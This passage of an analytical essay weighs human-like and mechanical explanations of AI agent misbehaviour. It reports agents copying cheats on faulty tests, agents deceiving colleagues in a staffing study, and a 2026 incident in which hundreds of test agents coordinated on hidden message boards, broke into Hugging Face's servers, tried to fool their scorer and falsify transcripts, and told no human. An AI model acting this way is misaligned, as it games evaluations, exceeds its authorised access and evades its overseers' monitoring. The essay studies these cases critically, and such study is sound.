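| The cheater's recommendation has no effect | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| One sentence about acceptance causes cheating | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

No single explanation fits every row. Score-seeking fits best, though it fails in the case where a person's fear of punishment should also have worked. An engineer relying on human social learning would have correctly predicted that cheating spreads but been badly wrong about how to stop it.

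On the persona account, each conversation is evidence about which character the model is playing, so an agent's own earlier cheating should be stronger evidence of its character than a teammate's cheating. But all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's, while 72 of 84 copied the same code presented as their own earlier attempt. Agents also used cheats written by other agents much more often than ones written by the experimenters (48 of 84, compared with 11). None of the explanations obviously accounts for this difference, although imitation might be easier when the code resembles what the model would write itself.

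A mechanical description was most useful for predicting how long the habit lasts. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so earlier events could affect an agent only through the text in its input, whereas a person who had learned to cheat would presumably still know how in a new setting. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

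Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, without labels. He planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This resembles how a rumour or fashion spreads, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The differences between models are also hard to explain by a general human-like tendency. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one. Vaid suggests that post-training differences may be partly responsible. He adds that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Predictions about what "AI agents" will do under social pressure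 therefore need to specify the model.

Vaid also looked for the influence of approval inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe that scored 0 for an agent working alone and 1 for an agent told that cheating was allowed. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw it without labels scored 0.35. The difference is in the direction he expected, but the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably.

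### Criticism of the experiments

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Some researchers then described chimpanzees as forming sentences in sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim for one such attempt, later studied films of Nim and concluded that he had mostly copied his trainers' signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers, like the ape researchers, risk reading human traits into behaviour, relying on striking anecdotes and working without a clear theory. In a 2026 position paper, Gupta and colleagues likewise object to giving a behaviour a psychological name and then treating the name as proof of the mental state.

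The criticism applies more to the early reports of blackmail and shutdown resistance than to the later experiments. Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined Palisade's result roughly as Terrace had examined Nim's signing, by looking for conditions in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

The philosopher Lins Costa (2026) argues in *The Ghost in the Grammar* that the problem begins earlier, when researchers design the test. She draws on Nietzsche's view that grammar leads people to imagine a doer behind every deed. In the blackmail scenario, researchers give the model the role of "Alex", an agent in a company. Lins Costa thinks that researchers who use the word "agentic" already assume the agency they later report as a discovery, and that such assumptions affect the model's behaviour as well as how it is interpreted.

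Researchers could test her claim about behaviour by running the same scenario with and without the name, the job and the talk of goals, to see whether blackmail is rarer without them. If it were, the wording of a test would be shown to influence its result, as the shutdown experiments have already shown for instructions. It wouldn't show that ascribing goals is a bad way to predict what the model does once it has the role.

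Researchers who run such tests have made related criticisms. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting instructions and unintended nudges can produce behaviour that seems to reveal a motive. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes the objections that testers went looking for bad behaviour, so nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use, and that an innocent explanation often fits as well.

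One response is to investigate each case separately. *Model Incrimination* sets out a procedure for telling malign intent from causes such as confusion. Investigators first list possible explanations and then test them, and the paper provides six environments for practice. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that careful changes to the prompt were by far the most effective way to test an explanation. In one case, the investigators traced a deception by the model DeepSeek R1 to its staying consistent with earlier behaviour that they had written into the conversation. They still describe R1 as "wanting" to be consistent, but this description leads to a specific prediction, that R1 should deceive less often without the invented history.

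### Forecasting the second half of a run

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) give the most direct defence of human terms as a tool for prediction. They argue that an observer who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than one who doesn't, and they say this usually held in their experiments.

In these experiments, AI agents represent four employees who have to divide up two tasks. Private messages reveal that two of the employees, Alice and Carol, refuse to work with their colleague Bob because he has harassed them. One of them has to join Bob for the work to go ahead, and another agent keeps asking for reasons. Alice's agent can't be honest, keep her secret and keep her off Bob's task all at the same time.

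Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, for instance about how well Alice suited the other task, and 66 misled people by presenting a true consideration as their real reason. The remaining 28 did neither. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

Taraz and colleagues assert the forecasting claim in an appendix on vocabulary and support it with a citation to Dennett rather than a measurement. In their results, they count deception, disclosure of secrets and completed tasks. To test the claim, they could show people the first half of each run, ask some of them to name the agent's goal, and have everyone forecast the rest.

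The forecasts would have to beat a simple rule based on how often each outcome occurs. Since 135 of the 140 agents tried to avoid Bob, always predicting this would be right 96% of the time, without reading the run. Always predicting that the staffing will fail would be right 77% of the time. A goal would need to help predict behaviour that varies more between agents, such as whether a particular agent will lie, disclose the secret or give in.

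Knowing the goal may not be enough for that. The share of agents that disclosed the secret fell from 71% with no instruction about confidentiality to 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strong one, although the wish to avoid Bob was the same. Honesty in one situation also did not predict honesty in another. In the main experiment, 11 of 20 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement, while every agent running on Kimi K3 made at least one. In a second experiment, a colleague called George offered Alice a meeting at the only time Bob was free. GPT-5.6 Sol used the meeting as an excuse in 8 of 10 runs, and Kimi K3 rarely did. A forecaster who had labelled GPT-5.6 Sol honest and Kimi K3 deceitful after the main experiment would have been wrong about both in the second, though stricter confidentiality instructions there may account for part of the change.

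The second experiment gives better evidence for ascribing goals than the claim in the appendix does. Taraz and colleagues repeated it without the harassment, so that Alice had no reason to avoid Bob. Her agent then usually offered to move George's meeting and took the task with Bob. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the same appointment as immovable only when that helped to avoid Bob, as someone who had ascribed that goal to the agent should have predicted.

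## A security incident described in rival terms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was not a planned experiment, so there was no comparison group, and hardly anyone had written down a prediction beforehand. But the incident soon became the main example in arguments about describing models in human terms. Some commentators explained it as the behaviour of a society and others as the result of how OpenAI had trained and tested its models, and people on both sides said nobody should have been surprised.

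### What the agents did and believed

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

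OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking puzzles. Each puzzle gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Tens of thousands of agents worked in parallel, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not lead to the flag. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the puzzles were impossible in this way.

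On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages where other agents could read them. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't just submit the flags, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so an agent could have had a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had.

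The agents therefore put most of their effort into understanding the scorer and finding ways to fool it. They described an agent as "poisoned" if its transcript already showed a flag from the wrong source. One agent with an unusually large budget of computing time became an organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments. On 10 and 11 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find clues about the scorer. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during its busiest period joined quickly. Many wrote that the attack went beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

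The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about numbers. Nobody could read so many long transcripts in six days, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them. That model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that their analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and may have made the collaboration look more impressive than it was.

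### The dispute about civilisations

On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. He described three secret civilisations at OpenAI, each rising from the ruins of the last, and said the second attacked Hugging Face. He compared the agent that started its message board to Philip of Macedon and the organiser to Alexander the Great. According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, his essay also included "brave comrades" and an agent "delighted" by its underground brotherhood. The two official reports, from OpenAI and the outside investigators, are more restrained. Olson (2026) points out in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that neither uses the word "civilizations".

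The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading" the next day, and many others joined the argument within days, as Hurley (2026) recounts in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*. Seth compared agents that follow their code to water running down a slope. The economist Christian Catalini blamed the training, saying the agents were solving the kind of problem developers had repeatedly trained them on. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also objected to describing the agents in human terms, while Henry Shevlin warned that too little anthropomorphism has its own dangers. Marcus (2026) found the essay compelling but sided with Seth in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

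Patel replied in an addendum, which Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reproduces in part. He wrote that if he met an alien species that behaved like this, he would not hesitate to call it a civilisation. He saw no value in avoiding words such as intention and motivation when the behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

Much of this dispute is not about prediction. Seth worries that human terms will distract people from OpenAI's poor security and persuade some of them that the agents are conscious. Neither he nor Patel offers much on prediction. Anyone who can see a slope can say where water will go, but for an agent the slope would be whatever its training had made probable, and the comparison with water doesn't show what that was. Patel defends human terms as a way to make sense of behaviour he already knows about, which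 is accommodation. Some of his words summarise the records well, since agents did give one another assignments and work towards a common goal, but it is harder to see what someone could forecast from knowing that they were brave.

Venkatesh Rao takes a position between the two in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, which he wrote with the help of AI. He describes a problem he calls "narrative overcompletion", in which a real resemblance reminds readers of a familiar kind of story and they then add details from it without evidence. For example, agents left notes that later agents used, which resembles inheritance, but a reader who thinks of heirs and dynasties may also assume loyalty, ambition and grief. Rao thinks the sceptics make a similar mistake when they treat the incident as an ordinary security failure, because weak security explains how the agents got out but not why they organised.

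His remedy is to describe what an agent did before interpreting it. An analyst can check whether an agent spent its remaining budget on an experiment that could benefit only other agents, but it is much harder to check whether the agent "sacrificed itself for its comrades."

Rao also accuses the agents themselves of overcompletion, because they built an elaborate theory of the scorer from little evidence. This is less convincing, because Wijk and colleagues report that the agents had read in the task instructions that they would fail if they used anything but the intended flaw, and had also read the ExploitGym paper. Their belief about the scorer was wrong but reasonable given those two sources.

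### Did anyone foresee the cooperation?

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) adds a more practical argument to those in his 2025 essay, which is that treating AIs as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as "stochastic parrots". He says that agents in the incident let others persuade them to sacrifice themselves, worked on things that helped only the group, and formed a hierarchy of planners and workers, while some argued or refused to cooperate. He thinks the human-like account explains all of this "out of the box", whereas someone who sees the agents as computer programs needs a new theory for each behaviour. He adds that people who took the human-like view "arguably" predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing AI agents as early as 2009.

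The 2009 blog post he links to is mostly about people. It argues that a nation of perfectly rational people need not lose a war to fanatical barbarians, even if no rational soldier would want to die for the others. If everyone is better off when some people fight, rational agents can find a way to make that happen. In one illustration, the AIs in a community can rewrite their own code. Each would rather be a civilian, but all of them would rather fight than surrender. They agree to hold a lottery, and before the draw each AI changes its code so that it will fight if chosen, even if this means marching calmly to its death.

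This does describe AIs that coordinate and sacrifice themselves, 17 years before the incident. As a prediction of the incident, it has three weaknesses.

The post's AIs cooperate because they are ideally rational and know this about one another, or because they can read one another's code. The post is less confident about humans, and suggests that a human army might need drugs for courage and the threat of shooting deserters. So it describes the AIs as highly idealised agents rather than humanlike ones. If it did predict anything, that was because it assumed they were rational.

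It also describes what such agents could do but doesn't predict what any real system would do. Today's kind of language model did not exist in 2009. If the agents at OpenAI had ignored one another, nobody would have concluded the post was wrong, because its defenders could have said these agents weren't rational enough.

The details also don't match, since the agents held no lottery and made no binding commitment in advance. The closest match is that most of them were copies of one model, and the post gives a reason for agents that understand one another's reasoning to cooperate. Someone could have turned this into a prediction, for instance that copies of the same model would take more risks for one another than for copies of a different one, but nobody appears to have done so before July.

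Goedecke's claim that the human-like account explains everything without further work has a different problem, which is that Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, also compares the agents with people and draws the opposite conclusion. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was alarmed that the agents coordinated and sacrificed themselves so readily, which he says humans have historically been very bad at. If he is right, anyone using humans as a guide would have expected less cooperation than there was. Both men already know the result, and each thinks the human comparison supports his view of it.

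The fourth item on Goedecke's list makes this worse. Some people cooperate and others refuse, so the human-like account fits both behaviors. It would be informative if it included a proportion. Wijk and colleagues describe about 700 agents that joined and one that declined to take part at all. Goedecke doesn't say whether a human analogy would have led anyone to expect a ratio like that among strangers asked to commit a crime.

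His choice of opponent also makes his task easier. In a footnote, he writes that anyone who expects stochastic parrots trained on human text to act like humans already holds the human-like view. By that standard, no rival view can lead to the same prediction, although it follows naturally from a mechanical account. His best example, the chess program Stockfish, isn't human-like at all. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" is a good explanation, but it supports only attributing goals to a system.

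### Which agents took the risks

Different explanations of the self-sacrifice lead to different expectations about which agents would volunteer. The group wanted to run experiments that could ruin the chances of whichever agent carried them out. If the agents were generous, those with good prospects should volunteer as well as those with bad ones. If each agent mainly wanted a good score, the volunteers should be agents that thought they had already lost. If the agents were following instructions, volunteering should depend mostly on whether somebody had asked them to.

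The records support all three to some extent, the second most strongly. Organisers looked for agents with little budget left and pressed reluctant ones by pointing out that they were already poisoned and had nothing to lose. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then reasoned that its own utility might be "already near zero" and went ahead. The agent that first thought of one kind of experiment also prepared to run it, but cancelled shortly before handing in its work because it estimated that the risk to its own task was larger than the likely benefit.

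However, an agent that cared only about its score would have had no reason to help others. Agents freely shared discoveries that couldn't improve their own results, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing. The simple score-seeking hypothesis, which did well in Vaid's experiments on cheating, doesn't predict this behavior.

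Training might explain the agents' cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, an agent may have treated a request from a stranger on the message board much as it would treat one from a teammate in training. Rao cites an example from OpenAI's own report, in which an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and proceeded. A person who had just worked out that something was forbidden would probably question a stranger's authority to permit it.

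Obedience can't be the whole explanation either. Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent. The investigation didn't cover how OpenAI had trained the models, so nobody outside the company can yet say how much of the cooperation their training explains.

None of these explanations fits one act of restraint well. An agent found that it could send email from a computer the group had taken over. It considered emailing a researcher a polite request for access to a dataset, and first asked the other agents whether they objected. One vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent complied. It would be very strange for people who had broken into a computer to refuse to ask politely for access. Perhaps safety training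 had covered messages to real people more thoroughly than attacks on servers, but that explanation, like the others, was devised after the event.

### What an experienced observer expected

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, published a list of five things she had got wrong before she saw the data. At that point she had followed AI agents closely for years and already knew that the attack had happened.

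| Subject | What Cotra had assumed | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents had escaped separately, or one had started several helpers | About 1,200 separate agents communicated, and about 700 attacked |
| Messages | Reports of agents leaving notes were garbled, or agents sometimes came across one another's files | Agents set up several message boards |
| Goal | Agents wanted to steal the answers | They had the answers and wanted to know how the scorer worked |
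| Altruism | She had not expected agents to take such risks for one another | Agents endangered their own tasks to inform the group |
| Concealment | Agents had not made sophisticated attempts to hide misbehaviour before | Agents worked hard to falsify their own transcripts, in order to fool the scorer |

Many people shared her mistake about the goal. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the aim as stealing solutions, and a Platformer journalist later acknowledged that he had been repeating the same error. The inference was sensible because models had cheated on tests before by looking for answers, and Hugging Face hosts a lot of data about tests.

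Cotra and the journalists were right that the agents wanted to pass, but they went wrong because they didn't know what the agents believed. The intentional stance needs both the desire and the belief. An agent that wants to pass will look for answers if it lacks them, but if it already has them and believes that an examiner will check how it got them, it will look for information about the examiner. The timing is also evidence against theft as the main motive, because the agents could produce flags for all their tasks more than a day before they turned to Hugging Face.

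Theft had some relevance, though. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators classified, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was information about the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had little time to check these classifications.

A vivid human comparison can preserve such an error. Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher who was not part of the investigation, told Axios that earlier cheating had been like students looking at an answer sheet. This time, he said, it was as if a whole class had tried to break into the teacher's office and rewrite their work from the answer key. The comparison conveys the scale, but it still has the students breaking in to get the answers. In a more accurate version, they would already have the right answers and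 would break in to find out whether the teacher reads their working.

In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Cheung points to another way the human comparison can mislead. A human wouldn't go to such lengths over a pointless test, so someone who took the comparison too literally would have concluded that the agents wouldn't either. Cheung recommends a weaker kind of anthropomorphism, which uses the idea of wanting but leaves open what the agent wants and how much.

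### Why nobody told the staff

Not one of the agents alerted a human being. Before the incident, a human analogy would have given conflicting advice about this. People in organisations sometimes report serious wrongdoing, and it takes only one. If each of 700 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them would is

0.99^700 ≈ 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. But people in groups also keep quiet, out of loyalty or fear or because they assume that somebody else will speak up. After the event, a storyteller can choose whichever of these fits, as with the flexible story about the agent whose colleague fakes its results.

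*How on earth did OpenAI train a model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the incident in terms of loyalty. It states that the great majority of the agents explicitly chose loyalty to other AIs over humans, and that they decided unanimously against informing anyone. Wijk and colleagues used software to search all of their transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans, and found between three and six examples, or less than half of one per cent. Since almost none of the agents considered alerting humans, they can't have decided unanimously against it.

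The few agents that considered reporting gave reasons that sound more like those of an employee with a narrow job description than those of a conspirator. One thought about reporting some exposed passwords and concluded that this wasn't its task. Another noted that it had no user to notify. Others took their concerns to the message board, as if it were the proper authority. Agents seldom wrote about hiding from humans, though they wrote constantly about getting past automated checks. If they had been acting out of loyalty to each other against humans, they should have mentioned humans much more in their reasoning. This doesn't rule loyalty out, because the search may have missed cases and an agent can have a motive that it never writes down.

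A mechanical account does better here. An agent that OpenAI had rewarded for completing tasks had probably received little or no reward for reporting other agents, and its input contained no obvious way to report them, so one would expect it to stay silent. Nearly all of the 700 agents were also copies of one model in similar situations, whereas the calculation above assumes that they chose independently, as 700 different people might. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio observes that running an agent a thousand times can mean making one mistake a thousand times. If one copy doesn't call for help, the next probably won't either.

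An experiment could distinguish loyalty from lack of opportunity. Researchers could give half the agents a clearly described way to report problems to staff. Loyal agents would not use it and might warn the others about it. If agents had stayed silent only because they saw no way to report, many should use it. In Vaid's study, the instructions asked agents to explain if they couldn't do a task, and some models reported the faulty test, though they were reporting a problem rather than a colleague.

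### What a mechanical account led people to expect

Salvaggio gives the most detailed mechanical explanation of the incident. OpenAI switched off the safeguards, gave the models tasks that had no solution and left a route to the internet open. It had also rewarded them for long chains of text that end in a checkable answer, so they kept producing text in search of one. He calls a large group of agents a "stochastic flock" and writes that no one should be surprised that they arrived at similar approaches or left notes for one another.

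Some of his evidence is strong. He reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. If the agents had discussed all tasks equally often, the share would have been 22%. The rate for unsolved tasks compared with the rest was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Tasks that no model had solved were about 47 times as likely as other tasks to come up on the message board, which is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove agents there. But we would expect the same from a human analogy, because students with an impossible exam also have more reason to cheat.

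He overstates the case in places. He writes that OpenAI turned off all of the model's safety mechanisms, but Wijk and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 Sol as the publicly available model with only its filters for hacking content switched off. They also understood that neither model was "helpful-only", meaning trained to comply with every request.

The larger difficulty is that Salvaggio wrote after both reports had come out. "It shouldn't surprise us" is as easy to say about a mechanical explanation as about a human one. The explanation should be judged by what somebody with the same facts would have forecast on 7 July. They would have known that the model was unusually persistent, that many of the tasks were impossible and that an automated program would mark the results. METR had also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often in June. This evidence made cheating very likely, but it pointed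 to thousands of agents cheating separately, not to a message board, an organiser with hundreds of assignments or a two-day attack on another company.

Precedent would have been the best guide for those. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June, less than two weeks before the main board appeared, agents were already leaving one another messages in the same internal system. OpenAI replaced that system on 6 July after an outage, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests the next day. Anyone who knew about the earlier boards could have predicted a new one by assuming that the agents would do the same thing again, without deciding whether they resemble people, programs or water.

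*To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (Salvaggio, 2026) is more moderate than its title suggests. Salvaggio accepts that it can be very useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but he objects to stopping there. He thinks this question should be combined with the design stance, which shows where the "trying" came from. That seems right for this incident. Talk of goals and beliefs explains why agents that had the answers attacked a company to learn about a scorer. Facts about their tasks and training help explain why so many of them had that goal at the same time.

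### If the agents had known the truth

This could be tested with a counterfactual from the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that the agents would have stopped if they had learned the truth about the scorer. If they attacked Hugging Face because they thought their flags were useless, an agent that learns its flag is good enough has no reason to continue.

Other explanations predict different behavior. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators had classified, 66 also showed an interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords, 44 seemed to be exploring whatever they found, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent that valued access for its own sake would keep attacking. One that wanted to help its peers might stop attacking but delay its own submission to share the good news with them. A purely mechanical explanation is that an agent in the middle of the attack has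 an input full of messages about it, and so may continue in the same vein for a while whatever it learns. The table lists what each explanation implies, though nobody has committed to these predictions in advance.

| Explanation | If the agent learns the truth before it starts | If it learns the truth during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| It wants a good score | Hands in its flag | Leaves and hands in its flag |
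| It is loyal to the other agents | Tells them, then hands in its flag | Tells them, then hands in its flag |
| It wants access for its own sake | Attacks anyway | Continues |
| It continues the pattern in its input | Hands in its flag | Continues for a while |

The incident itself offers only hints. The chief organiser had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software the agents were supposed to exploit. It lost interest when others found no connection, as we would expect of an agent with a definite purpose. Activity also declined when the attack produced nothing useful about the scorer. But many agents stopped running at the same moment, apparently because they were shut down from outside, so the attack's failure alone can't explain the decline.

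One suitable experiment, among several that Rao proposes, would change what agents believe about the scorer but keep the real scorer the same. Researchers would build a sealed copy of the environment, with impossible tasks, a message board and an imitation of an outside company to attack. Some agents would receive the original instructions. Others would also learn that the scorer checks only the flag. If Millière is right, attacks should be common in the first group and rare in the second.

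Handing in a flag ends an agent's run, so if an agent submits at once, researchers can't tell whether it would have gone on attacking. They should let agents keep working after submitting. The agents also have to believe the correction. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini often suspected that a message was part of the challenge, and agents on the message board had learned to worry about impostors. The correction should therefore appear in the task instructions, and researchers should check that agents rely on it.

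The third detail is the number of separate groups. Agents on one message board influence one another, so 700 of them don't amount to 700 pieces of evidence. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the total number of agents, m is the number on each board and r is how strongly the behaviour of agents on the same board is correlated. Suppose r is 0.5. Then 700 agents on a single board are worth about two independent cases, while 1,000 agents divided among 20 boards are worth about 39. The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about every explanation of the incident, since all of them rest largely on one board.

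Before METR began its own investigation, it set out what researchers would need to investigate causes. According to The Decoder, they should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should also have the complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

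The investigators received some of this. OpenAI gave them transcripts, answered their questions and arranged conversations with nine of its researchers. But they could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. In a statement quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the company said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted research access to it. No one appears to have published a rerun that changes what the agents believe about the scorer. Outsiders could try one with the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but copies of Sol made up only about 5% of the agents, so a negative result would leave most of the incident unexplained.

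### Forecasts made since the incident

In late August, after the incident, Cotra wrote that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, meaning copies that keep running there without permission. She based this on how many more agents were involved than in earlier incidents, how much more they cooperated and how much longer their plans were. Her forecast uses agent-like terms but doesn't depend on any resemblance to people. The six months end in late February 2027, so as of early December 2026 the forecast is still open.

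Cotra's prediction will also be hard to score. Agents might have the capability she predicted without using it, and if they used it successfully, the deployment would be hidden. The fairest way to score the prediction would be a controlled test in which agents try to set up such a deployment in a realistic imitation of a company while a separate team tries to find it. Cotra would need to say beforehand how long the deployment must survive to count.

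The other writers have been less specific. Goedecke concludes that nobody should be surprised if AIs act more like humans and less like ordinary programs in future, but he gives no date or measure. Salvaggio writes that developers who train a model to find weaknesses should expect it to find them, which hardly anyone would dispute. Both could make riskier forecasts about the next time a company runs a thousand agents on tasks that include impossible ones. They could predict what share of the agents will refuse to cheat and what share will report the ones that cheat, Goedecke from his knowledge of people and Salvaggio from his knowledge of the training.
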